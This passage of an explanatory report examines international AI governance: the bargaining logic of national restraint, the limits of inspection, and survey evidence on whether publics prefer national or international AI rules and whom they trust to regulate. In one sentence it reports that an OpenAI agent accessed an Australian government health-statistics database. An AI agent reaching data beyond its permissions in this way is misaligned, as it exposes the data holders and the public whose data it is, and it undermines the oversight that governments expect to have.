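Restraint is harder to classify, because it depends on how dangerous governments think AI is. Suppose a country that presses ahead alone gains 4 and its rival loses 4, and that these effects cancel out if both press ahead. Each country that presses ahead also adds some chance of a disaster in which both would lose 100. If that chance is 1 per cent, a country that presses ahead alone expects to gain 3, and its rival expects to lose 5. If both press ahead, each expects to lose 2. Each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, so this is a collaboration problem, and a treaty would need inspectors. If the chance is above 4 per cent, each does better by holding back, so both do so without a treaty. At 5 per cent, for example, a country that presses ahead alone expects to lose 1.

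A scientific panel with no powers could therefore matter a good deal if it changed what governments believe about the risk. It would help less if each government trusted its own developers and feared only its rival's, because both would then put the risk from their own work at 1 per cent and continue.

An agency that inspected AI would have difficulty observing what it was meant to inspect. Croatian engineers can trace interference to an Italian mast, and in the 1960s each superpower could watch the other's launches. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could probably find the largest data centres and count the chips in them. They would learn much less about what a model was being trained to do. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, there is almost nothing left to inspect. Rules based on computing power would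 also need frequent revision as training became more efficient, and governments revise treaties slowly. The limits on satellite power that the FCC abandoned in 2026 were designed for constellations proposed in the 1990s.

About 90 per cent of the largest machines' computing power is in the United States and China, so a deal on restraint needs very few signatures. That makes bargaining simpler than it was in radio, where any country could interfere with another's signals. It also gives other countries less leverage, except the few that supply chips or chip-making equipment. The superpowers could accept the IAEA because it did not inspect their own weapons plants, but an agency for advanced AI would have to start with the United States and China.

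Joint licensing needs less trust, because each government would supervise its own companies and the outside body would check only the national regulator. The threat to withhold chips works only on countries that cannot make their own, so it is weakest against China. Countries pooled their satellites through Intelsat while only one of them could launch any. Several American companies can already build advanced AI without partners, so a shared laboratory faces the problem that ended Intelsat. A laboratory limited to safety research is the easiest of these to imagine, since a company could use its results without giving up its lead.

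### The case for each level

The strongest argument for national governance is that computing power is concentrated. An American law would reach about three-quarters of it without a treaty, and American courts could enforce the law. National rules are also easier to correct, as the EU found when it rewrote its timetable. Many of AI's harms also stay within one country. If a Brazilian employer uses a biased program to reject Brazilian applicants, Brazil can deal with it. And countries that disagree as much about rights as they did in Geneva would lose something by accepting a uniform rule.

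Other harms do cross borders. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australians have no vote on how the United States supervises OpenAI, just as Croatian listeners have no vote on Italian transmitters. A government that regulates alone slows only its own companies, though much of the safety benefit goes to people abroad and a rival may take the lead. This is the strongest argument for international rules, and it applies mainly to the most capable systems. Britain says it will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards.

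Any treaty would still depend on national law, because companies own most of the technology. Britain could promise nothing about Marconi's stations in 1903 because it had no power to license them. The American government is now in roughly the same position. It has ruled out licensing AI developers, so it could not carry out a treaty that required licensing. Marconi fought the rules, whereas Amodei and Altman are asking for some, though they may also expect common rules to bind their competitors.

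## Do people want AI governed internationally?

The best evidence on public opinion comes from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). Overall, respondents slightly preferred international rules for AI to national ones. Their preference for rules that put safety ahead of innovation was about four times as strong. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones.

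### How a conjoint experiment works

People asked only whether they support international rules for AI can say yes without giving anything up. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between whole proposals, and their choices show which features matter most to them. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each person two proposals side by side and varied three features at random.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
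|---|---|---|
| Objective | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Author | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Someone might, for example, have to choose between a national safety rule written by a government and an international innovation rule written by companies. If they choose the first, any of its three features could be the reason. But over thousands of random pairs, international proposals are as likely as national ones to favour safety and to come from governments. If people still choose the international proposals more often, it must be because they are international.

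Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about war. In each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). In total, they judged 256,302 proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg had registered their main hypotheses beforehand, including that people would prefer the international level, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the answers.

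The survey described international rules as ones "agreed internationally by many countries", without mentioning an agency, inspectors or a voting rule. Respondents who chose the international level could have been picturing anything from an informal club to a powerful inspectorate, and would not have been thinking about a vote their own country might lose.

### Safety first, level a distant second

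People slightly preferred international proposals to national ones, choosing about 51.5 per cent of the former and 48.5 per cent of the latter. The gap of 2.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 3.8) is very unlikely to be chance. People also preferred proposals written by governments to those written by companies, again by 2.9 points. The gap was larger between proposals that aimed at safety, of which people chose about 56 per cent, and those that aimed at innovation, of which they chose about 44 per cent, a difference of 12.5 points.

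Each of these percentages is a marginal mean, which is the share of all proposals with a given feature that people chose, averaged over every combination of the other features. Marginal means slightly understate people's preferences here, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals were international or both were national, so the choice could not show which level people preferred. When one proposal was international and the other national, people chose the international one about 53 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, they chose safety over innovation about 61 per cent of the time.

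The effects roughly add up, so the results also show what people would give up. They would choose an international safety rule written by governments 59 per cent of the time, and a national one 56 per cent of the time. They would choose an international innovation rule written by governments only 47 per cent of the time, less often than a national safety rule written by companies (53 per cent). Few people seem to want international rules enough to accept innovation instead of safety as the objective.

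The ratings differed even less. An international proposal scored 0.06 points higher than a national one on the seven-point scale, and a safety proposal scored 0.22 points higher than one for innovation. The most popular of the eight combinations scored about 4.8 and the least popular about 4.5, both above the midpoint of 4, so most people who preferred an international rule were probably not against a national one. Asked more generally whether AI requires regulation, people gave an average answer of 5.3 out of 7, and no country's average was below 4.7.

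Two findings suggest that many people did not hold strong views on whether AI rules should be national or international. People chose the proposal listed first 56 per cent of the time, regardless of content, so a proposal's position on the screen affected their choice about four times as much as its level did. The order was random, so this does not bias the results. The preference for international rules was also 2.8 points stronger in the third block of questions than in the first, a difference nearly as large as the average effect. People may have been forming a view as they answered, or they may have been tired and relying on a rule of thumb.

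Inattention explains little of why preferences were weak. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which required ticking only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a question about news. If all of them had answered at random, the gap between levels of governance would have been nearly 5 points among those who passed. In fact, those who passed had only slightly stronger preferences.

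### Stronger for war

People preferred international rules by 5.0 points for AI in warfare (interval 3.7 to 6.4), 2.2 points for AI in the workplace and 1.5 points for AI in policing. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this difference to spillovers, which are most obvious in war. The same order would follow from Oates's argument about central and local government. A biased police program mostly harms people in the country that uses it, while one country's autonomous weapons threaten its neighbours.

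The wording may have contributed, however. Before each block, respondents read a short text about benefits and risks. The text on warfare mentioned arms races and "compliance with international laws of war", while those on work and policing mentioned lost jobs, bias and privacy. So only the choice of level for military AI came just after a mention of international law. The spillovers are real, but the experiment does not show how many respondents would have thought of them unprompted.

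Support for international AI rules also varied with attitudes to cooperation in general. Before the experiment, respondents said whether their country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its sovereignty. Those who agreed clearly preferred international rules for AI, while those who disagreed had essentially no preference. Left–right ideology made little difference. People with high education, high income and a professional job were no keener on international rules than people with none of these.

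People who saw AI as risky preferred safety over innovation much more strongly than other people did, but their views on who should write the rules, and at what level, differed less from other people's. A frightening incident might therefore increase demand for strict rules without much increasing demand for international ones.

### The split between countries

The seven-country average hides a large disagreement. The table gives each gap in percentage points, and a negative number means people preferred the opposite.

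| Country | International over national | 95% interval | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.0 | 3.9 to 10.1 | 14.2 | −3.0 |
| India | 5.4 | 2.6 to 8.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Brazil | 4.6 | 3.0 to 6.2 | 9.3 | −2.6 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 2.9 to 5.5 | 21.0 | 5.7 |
| United Kingdom | 3.4 | 0.5 to 6.2 | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| United States | 0.4 | −0.9 to 1.7 | 16.8 | 2.8 |
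| China | −4.0 | −5.4 to −2.7 | 1.3 | 10.5 |

Respondents in five countries favoured international rules for AI, Chinese respondents favoured national ones, and Americans had no statistically significant preference. The split persisted for military AI, where Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules and Americans again had no significant preference.

The order among the first five countries is much less certain, because their intervals overlap. Online panels reach few people with little schooling. Only 3 per cent of the British sample and 4 per cent of the South African sample were in the lowest education group, so the survey company gave these people extra weight, in some cases more than 16 times the average. Such weighting makes estimates less precise. A standard formula suggests that the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as 300 equally weighted respondents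 would, and the South African figure is about the same. Without the weights, the estimates are in the same direction and are similar or slightly larger.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to accept international governance because their countries are ahead. Governments have often acted this way, as the United States did once it no longer needed its partners in Intelsat. But two countries are too few to test the idea. China and the United States also have the largest economies and military budgets in the group, either of which could make people want to keep control national. Britain, Germany and India rank among the world's top ten in AI on the index Lundgren and Tallberg use, but people there prefer international governance.

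The Chinese result might also partly reflect caution. Chinese respondents preferred government authorship by more than 10 points, which could reflect real confidence in the state or a reluctance to express distrust of it to a stranger. Caution is unlikely to explain the whole preference, because choosing between two hypothetical proposals reveals a respondent's views less openly than answering a direct question.

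### A gap is not a majority

The "53 to 47" figure is a count of choices, so it does not show that 53 per cent of people want AI governed internationally. Very different populations could produce the same count.

International rules can win most of the choices even when three people in four prefer national ones. Suppose a quarter of people care only about having international rules and always choose them. The other three-quarters compare proposals first on safety, then on who writes the rules, and use their preference for national rules only to break ties. When one proposal is national and the other international, the two tie on both features a quarter of the time. The larger group then chooses the national proposal, and otherwise it splits evenly, so it chooses the international one 37.5 per cent of the time. Together, the two groups choose the international proposal 53 per cent of the time.

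The real respondents were not like this, since these imaginary ones would favour safety far more heavily than 61 to 39. But the example shows why we can't infer from an average how many people are on each side, because it combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it. For the same reason, a gap of 3 points doesn't mean that only 3 per cent of people care. Nearly everyone might lean slightly towards international rules but base most of their choices on something else.

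### Are governments out of step?

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the main approaches to regulating AI are "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". They judge that the EU's approach comes closest to what people want. The least popular combination in the experiment was a national rule, written by industry to promote innovation, which they consider roughly the American approach. They argue that governments would gain lasting support by putting safety first, strengthening public oversight and investing in international coordination.

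There is good evidence that Americans put AI safety ahead of innovation. They preferred safety by 16.8 points, and governments to companies by 2.8 points, and polls with quite different questions gave similar results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 86 per cent of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

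The claim is much weaker for the level of governance. Lundgren and Tallberg write that China's model diverges from citizens' preferences here, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules. China's model diverges only from the average of seven countries, and there is no obvious reason why that average should bind China. The American government's refusal of international control does not contradict public opinion either, because Americans have no clear preference.

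The average also depends on giving each country equal weight. If the seven countries were weighted by population, India and China would nearly cancel each other out, and the preference for international rules would fall to about 1.2 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Neither weighting is wrong, but a finding about what "citizens" want should not depend on which one is used.

Military AI may be a stronger example of misalignment between what people want and how AI is governed, though Lundgren and Tallberg do not press this point. People most want international rules for military AI, but the Council of Europe's AI treaty exempts national security. However, people in the two countries with the most advanced AI did not share this preference.

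Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge three limits. The experiment varied only three features of regulation, with two versions of each, which leaves out much of what real regulation involves. Seven countries cannot represent the world, and the survey captured opinion at a single moment. The first limit matters most for the question of level, because governments have mainly argued about how much power to hand over, and the experiment compared national rules with shared ones without asking about that. When the White House science adviser rejected "centralized control" in September 2025, he was rejecting a stronger form of international governance than the survey offered. Respondents who chose the international level might also reject centralized control.

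### Treaties and agencies in other polls

Most other polls measure approval of a single proposal, and these usually find much more support. In a University of Maryland survey, 74 per cent of Americans favoured working towards a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly. Before answering, respondents judged arguments for and against the proposal, and majorities found both sides' arguments convincing.

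This result is compatible with the experiment, in which Americans had no preference for international rules on military AI, because the two surveys measured different things. Someone who approves equally of a treaty and a strong national law would say yes in Maryland's survey and choose either level in the experiment. The Maryland proposal was also a ban on a particular weapon, whereas the experiment's proposals might have promoted military innovation. The 74 per cent shows that most Americans would accept an international agency for this purpose, but not that they would prefer one to a national ban.

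When the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) survey directly asked 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June who should lead on AI standards, 62 per cent chose the government and 24 per cent chose companies. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, Americans faced a similar choice as one feature among three, and government-written proposals won by only about 52 to 48. The wording and samples differed, so one result can't be used to calculate the other, but a gap of a few points in a conjoint experiment can evidently accompany a large majority on a direct question. A direct question might well find majority support for international rules in India or South Africa, where the experiment found larger gaps on the level of governance.

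The same American survey found that Democrats favoured international coordination more than Republicans did, while Republicans were more supportive of measures presented as national security. The widest partisan gap was over export controls on AI, which 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported. The average near zero among Americans in the experiment could therefore result from opposing views cancelling out, though the experiment found little difference between left and right.

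International bodies do better in US polls that offer a list of possible decision-makers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 who should determine the development of expert-level AI and of superhuman AI. For both, the three most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth.

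This is some evidence of support for international oversight, but the word "scientific" may explain much of that support. Two of the three leading answers were scientific organisations, and only one of those was described as international. An international scientific organisation also doesn't necessarily have states as members. CERN does, but many scientific unions do not. Someone who wants scientists to decide may be unwilling to leave the decision to a conference of governments.

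In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) also asked Americans about ways of overseeing AI. Respondents considered American dominance in AI very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably, yet they preferred multinational arrangements and partnerships between governments and companies. But these questions concern confidence in particular kinds of body as much as whether rules should be national or international, and people can hold different views on the two.

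Support for national AI rules does not imply a preference for them over international ones. Quinnipiac found that 91 per cent of Americans thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Someone who would prefer a worldwide treaty could give the same answer, since a treaty would need American law to carry it out.

Comparisons across more countries are scarcer. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a collection of published surveys, includes ten questions on international AI governance from two organisations, covering ten countries. Average agreement is 61.6 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for AI regulation in general and 63.3 per cent for a federal AI agency. The ordering is plausible, since more people will want some form of regulation than any particular form. But the questions come from different countries and use different wording, so the ten-question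 average isn't an estimate for any population, and the difference between 61.6 and 63.3 means very little.

A larger online survey measured attitudes to digital technology in 16 economies, including Argentina, Canada, France, India and Indonesia. Ipsos carried it out between 21 February and 7 March 2025 with Carleton University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. *Click, Trust, Rule* (Hampson, Samson and Simpson, 2025) presents the results. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, two-thirds of respondents trusted the internet, four points more than before, but they were increasingly uneasy about how AI would affect their lives.

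Unease of this kind is a poor predictor of whether people want AI governed nationally or internationally. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, it was associated with a stronger demand for safety, which people can direct at their own parliament as easily as at the United Nations. Of the seven publics, German and British respondents cared most about safety, but Indians, who cared far less about it, supported international rules at least as strongly.

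## Whom do people trust to oversee AI?

People who want international rules for AI may still distrust every institution that could write them. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports results from a spring 2025 survey in 25 countries. The European Union was the only international body people rated, and they trusted it to regulate AI effectively almost as often as they trusted their own country. They trusted the United States and China much less. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the figures for people's own countries from the same survey.

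| Regulator | Median who trust it | Median who don't | Some high figures | Some low figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | India, 89% | Greece, 22% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | Germany and the Netherlands, about 70% | Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, about a third or less |
| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya, 60% or more | Most of Europe |
| China | 27% | 60% | Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, more trust than distrust | Japan, 7% |

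Each median is the figure for the middle country of the 25, not a share of the world's population. The medians also don't show how people within a country compare the regulators. Only 22 per cent of Greeks trust Greece to regulate AI, but around 40 per cent trust the EU. Americans trust the EU about as much as their own country (43 per cent against 44), and fewer distrust the EU (40 per cent against 47).

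The EU can fine AI companies, so public trust in it suggests that people can trust an international body with enforcement powers. Trust from outside the EU is weaker evidence. Majorities in Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia, Australia and Canada trust the EU on AI, but they have little to lose by approving of it, because EU law applies to their companies only if they do business in Europe.

### What goes with trust

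People who have a favourable opinion of a power are much more likely to trust it to regulate AI. In Poland, 61 per cent of people who like the EU trust it to do so, compared with 17 per cent of those who dislike it. In Turkey, the equivalent figures are 57 and 12 per cent for the United States, and 55 and 21 per cent for China. Few respondents are likely to have studied all three powers' AI rules, so many probably answered from their overall feeling about each power. If so, a war or a trade dispute could change trust in a country's AI regulation even if its AI rules stayed the same.

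Trust also varies with people's politics. In the Netherlands, 85 per cent of people on the left trust the EU on AI, compared with 61 per cent of those on the right. Trust in the United States is higher on the right, with 53 per cent of right-leaning Australians trusting it, compared with 15 per cent of those on the left. In most countries, supporters of the governing party trust their own country more than other people do. Age makes the most difference to trust in China, which 54 per cent of Spaniards under 35 trust on AI, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 50 and over. In 19 countries, people with more education are more likely to trust the EU.

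These patterns are good evidence that trusting a regulator is different from supporting international governance. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, neither ideology nor being highly educated and well off made much difference to whether people preferred international rules. Ideology and education seem to have more effect on which regulators people trust than on whether they want AI governed internationally.

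People who are more excited than concerned about AI tend to trust regulators more, so those with the most reason to want a strict regulator have the least trust in the existing ones. In Greece, 62 per cent of the excited trust the EU to regulate AI, compared with 30 per cent of the concerned, and the gap in trust in Greece itself is 35 points. Perhaps some people are optimistic about everything, or perhaps those who expect good regulation feel free to be excited.

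Trust in a regulator can increase support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive of regulation, while those who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive. This makes sense, because people have more reason to want regulation if they expect it to work, and less if they think companies will behave well without it. The study also found that trust in government, in the industry and in the technology were distinct attitudes, so a single question about "trust in AI" would not distinguish between them.

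### Do people look abroad because they distrust their own government?

A comparison across countries points against this expectation, although the Greek figures fit it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, reports an Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. On average, 54 per cent trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81 per cent, and lowest in the United States, at 31 per cent. Six of the countries in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment are also in this poll.

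| Country | Preference for international over national rules, in points | Trust own government to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7.0 | 55% |
| India | 5.4 | 65% |
| Brazil | 4.6 | 48% |
| Germany | 4.2 | 49% |
| Britain | 3.4 | 39% |
| United States | 0.4 | 31% |

The two columns are in nearly the same order. One possible reason is that governments negotiate international rules and then have to carry them out, so people who trust their own government may expect more from an international agreement.

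However, six countries are far too few to establish this, and the order of the first five is uncertain. China would also be an exception, since people there preferred national rules but seem to trust their government. A pattern across countries also may not hold among people within one country. After their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked the same people how much confidence they had in their government, the United Nations and technology companies, so their data could be used to test the idea within each country.

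The levels of trust are less certain than the order of the countries. Poushter and colleagues at Pew found 89 per cent trust among people in India, while Ipsos found 65 per cent in the same spring. In the United States, the figures were 44 and 31 per cent. Pew asked people about their country and Ipsos asked about their government, and someone who dislikes the present government may still trust the country's courts and civil service. Differences in how the two firms recruited respondents may also have contributed to the gap.

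### Americans and Chinese on each other

Pew's 25 countries did not include China. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in China and the United States. In both countries, people trusted their own government most on AI and the rival's government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between.

Americans and Chinese would have no obvious reason to reach opposite conclusions if they were judging only how well each government regulates AI. Li attributes the pattern to geopolitical competition and to people's tendency to favour their own group. Caution among Chinese respondents could also raise the figure for their own government, but it would hardly explain why the American answers mirror the Chinese ones.

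An agency that seemed to be controlled by the United States or China would therefore start at a serious disadvantage in the other country. Only 13 per cent of Americans trust China to regulate AI effectively and 76 per cent do not, according to the Pew Research Center. The EU's middle position in both of Li's surveys makes it a less provocative regulator, although neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown any wish to follow EU rules.

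Li also found that people who saw AI as good for society and favoured international cooperation trusted a wider range of actors, including the rival. Li suggests that messages about shared benefits and collaboration might narrow the gap, but the correlation is weak support for this. People inclined to trust foreigners may favour cooperation for that reason, in which case hearing about shared benefits would do little to raise trust among everybody else.

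### Who should run the most capable systems?

Sargent and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. They first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 48 per cent chose 10 and 78 per cent chose 6 or more.

The researchers then asked whom people would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Respondents could pick one of seven answers, shown in random order: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary, or none of the above.

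"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose something else, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, so at least one partnership received more than a quarter of those answers. Since "none of the above" was more common than either partnership, more than a fifth of all respondents must have chosen it.

Sargent and colleagues treat that answer as having no opinion, but it may also have been a considered rejection of everyone on the list. There was no "don't know" option, so people who had never thought about the matter would have ticked the same box as people who distrusted all the candidates. The difference is important for anyone designing an agency, because people with no opinion might come to trust a new body once they had seen it work, while those who distrusted all the candidates have already considered similar bodies and rejected them.

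The words "manage and operate" also make this an odd question about regulation. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants but doesn't run them, whereas CERN runs its own laboratory. Someone who wants Google to keep operating its models under strict federal law could reasonably answer "private firms". Someone who answered "a multinational partnership" may have been imagining a shared laboratory rather than inspections of private ones.

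The researchers chose this wording because they thought people would find it easier than an abstract question about governance, and because some proposals would restrict who may run the most capable models. Their result is therefore more relevant to plans for a shared AI laboratory than to those for an inspection agency.

### How worry about China changes the answers

Sargent and colleagues also asked how concerned people would be if China led the world in AI, and 38 per cent chose 10 out of 10. The researchers then estimated how these views related to the choice of manager, holding constant age, sex, income and other views on AI. The table below uses their estimates to compare people whose answers differ by five points on a scale, such as 5 and 10. Each number is how many times higher the odds are of choosing that answer instead of "none of the above".

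| Five points more on | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | US government | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about Chinese leadership | 0.8 (not significant) | 1.2 (not significant) | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Importance of monitoring AI | 2.8 | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.7 | 0.6 |

People who worry more about China are more likely to choose American managers, public or private. Over the same five points, the odds of choosing the multinational partnership instead of the US government fall by about 60 per cent. The estimates show no clear movement from the partnership to "none of the above".

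People who strongly want AI to be monitored have nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership to manage it, and they are less likely to favour private firms. Many Americans want monitoring and also worry about Chinese competition, so a debate focused on that competition might lead them to prefer a different manager for AI than a debate focused on safety would.

People who thought American leadership in AI was important were more likely to choose each of the named options, even a foreign government, over "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues conclude that these people were simply more likely to have an opinion. Men chose each of the two partnerships more often than women did, and people in households with incomes above $50,000 chose them more often than those in the poorest households.

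### Why the two American results can both be true

Li found that Americans trust their own government most, but in the RAND survey the US government ranked below the partnerships. The different answer options explain much of this difference. Li compared levels of trust in separate actors, including the rival government. RAND's respondents had to choose a single manager, and both partnerships could include the US government.

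Suppose 60 per cent of Americans want their government to be involved and divide evenly among the three answers that allow it. The two partnerships would then get 40 per cent between them and the US government alone 20, even if all of these people trusted the US government more than any other actor. They may only want another actor to be involved as well. An American who would rate the government at 5 out of 10, the EU at 4 and China at 1 fits Li's ranking, and has good reason to prefer a partnership to a government they rate at only 5.

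RAND's list also didn't name the partners. A respondent could imagine the United States working with Britain, Canada and Japan, which few Americans would find alarming. Li's results and the effect of worry about China in RAND's own survey both suggest that a partnership including China would do worse. That weakens the RAND result as evidence for a worldwide agency, which would have to include China.

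### The United Nations

American evidence on whether people trust the UN with AI goes back to June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) asked 2,000 American adults how much confidence they had in various institutions to manage AI "in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five institutions chosen at random.

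No institution had the confidence of a majority. Forty-one per cent of people had "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence in technology companies as a group, and 26 per cent had that much in the federal government. The UN was in the same low tier as the federal and state governments, and only Facebook ranked clearly lower. The survey came soon after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data, but Facebook had already been the least trusted in a smaller pilot the year before.

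Research organisations run by several governments (CERN was the example given) did relatively well, so the UN's weaker result was probably not due to its being international. About one person in five answered "don't know" for the less familiar organisations, so some of the confidence in CERN may have been confidence in scientists generally. The same may be true of the Future of Life Institute's results.

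People also had more confidence in "tech companies" than in any of the large companies that Zhang and Dafoe named. Similarly, they may trust a hypothetical "multinational partnership" more than a real international agency with a history, a headquarters and some unpopular members.

Zhang and Dafoe point out that their question covers only whether an institution would serve the public interest. Pew's question is about whether a regulator would be effective. Someone who fully trusts a body would expect both, but it is easy to expect only one. For example, people might expect a well-meaning UN office with no power over American companies to serve the public interest but not to be effective.

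### American trust in 2026

Americans' trust in national oversight of AI now depends heavily on who holds the White House. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
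|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The national figure for the government rose by only 5 points because Republicans became more confident while Democrats lost confidence. Fox News has also found voters' doubts about federal regulation of AI largely steady since 2023, with 63 per cent lacking faith in it. Totals like these can stay steady even when many people change their minds, which can make distrust look more settled than it is. Even so, most Republicans lacked confidence in 2026, when their own party was in power.

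*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults carried out from 24 to 28 September 2026 by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent said the Democrats, 21 per cent said the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI and 67 per cent disapproved.

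In the same poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Many people must therefore want the government to do something they don't trust it to do. Earlier research found the same combination in other fields. Zhang and Dafoe cite one study in which people who distrusted others were more likely to want regulation, even if they thought their government was corrupt. A later study found that people wanted government regulation if they trusted the government more than they trusted large companies. If so, people can support rules made by a government they trust very little, provided they trust the industry even less.

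Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September 2026, 45 per cent said they had no trust in them at all, 29 per cent answered "not so much" and only 3 per cent had a lot. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 41 per cent who had confidence in technology companies in 2018, since people may think better of a company than of its boss. Pew's figures for companies did not change between 2024 and 2026.

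Americans who distrust both the government and the companies might prefer someone independent of both. Most people in Quinnipiac's poll supported "independent" safety standards, and independent experts ranked first, at 71 per cent, when Fathom's *AI Governance* measured whom Americans trust to govern AI. But somebody has to appoint and pay the experts, and their standards will bind a company only if a government, or a body that governments have set up, enforces them.

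## How much do the answers depend on the question?

Between 34 and 81 per cent of Americans favour some form of international governance for AI, depending on what pollsters ask. The lowest figure comes from a survey for Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit that wanted to know which drawbacks make people stop supporting rules.

The firm Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Respondents first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI. They then considered the same principles with trade-offs attached, and finally chose between conflicting principles.

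### When the cost is American control

Eighty-three per cent supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) until people understand the risks better. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Only 47 per cent supported international cooperation to manage the slowdown, and 34 per cent did when it would require the United States to cede control.

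The first drop is the larger one. At least 36 per cent of respondents must have wanted a slowdown without supporting international coordination, before any mention of a loss of control. Some may distrust foreign governments. Others may have pictured the United States slowing down alone and overlooked the main reason for wanting a treaty, which is that rivals would otherwise carry on.

Mentioning other drawbacks made little difference. Eighty-seven per cent still thought accountability was important "even if this creates liability risks for companies", and 86 per cent wanted verification "even if it slows innovation". Fathom concludes that people want AI they can trust, "but not at the cost of American leadership". However, the coordination question was about control, and a country can lose its lead in AI while keeping control of its own rules.

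In April 2026, the polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might mean ceding the lead to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. A survey in March 2025 had a similar result, although most of the same voters also wanted to keep America's lead.

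These answers concern only national rules. Together with Fathom's, they suggest that many Americans would risk their country's lead in AI but are reluctant to let other countries decide. This makes some sense, because a government that falls behind under its own rules can repeal them, but it needs other governments' consent to change a treaty.

When Fathom's respondents had to choose, 49 per cent preferred international coordination on AGI and 41 per cent preferred that the United States keep full control of its AI. Republicans were the only group to favour national control. The 49 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 34 per cent who supported coordination when the loss of control was explicit, since coordination presumably means giving up some control in both questions. At least 15 per cent of respondents must have chosen coordination only in the forced choice. Respondents could reject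 the proposal on its own without accepting an alternative, which the forced choice did not allow.

*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, in which 51 per cent wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries and 49 per cent wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. The same voters agreed much more about what the rules should do, with 80 per cent preferring to protect the public and 19 per cent preferring to promote innovation.

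### After hearing both sides

Researchers at the University of Maryland try to find out what people would want if they knew more. They give respondents a briefing on each proposal and arguments for and against it, and have experts on both sides check the whole text.

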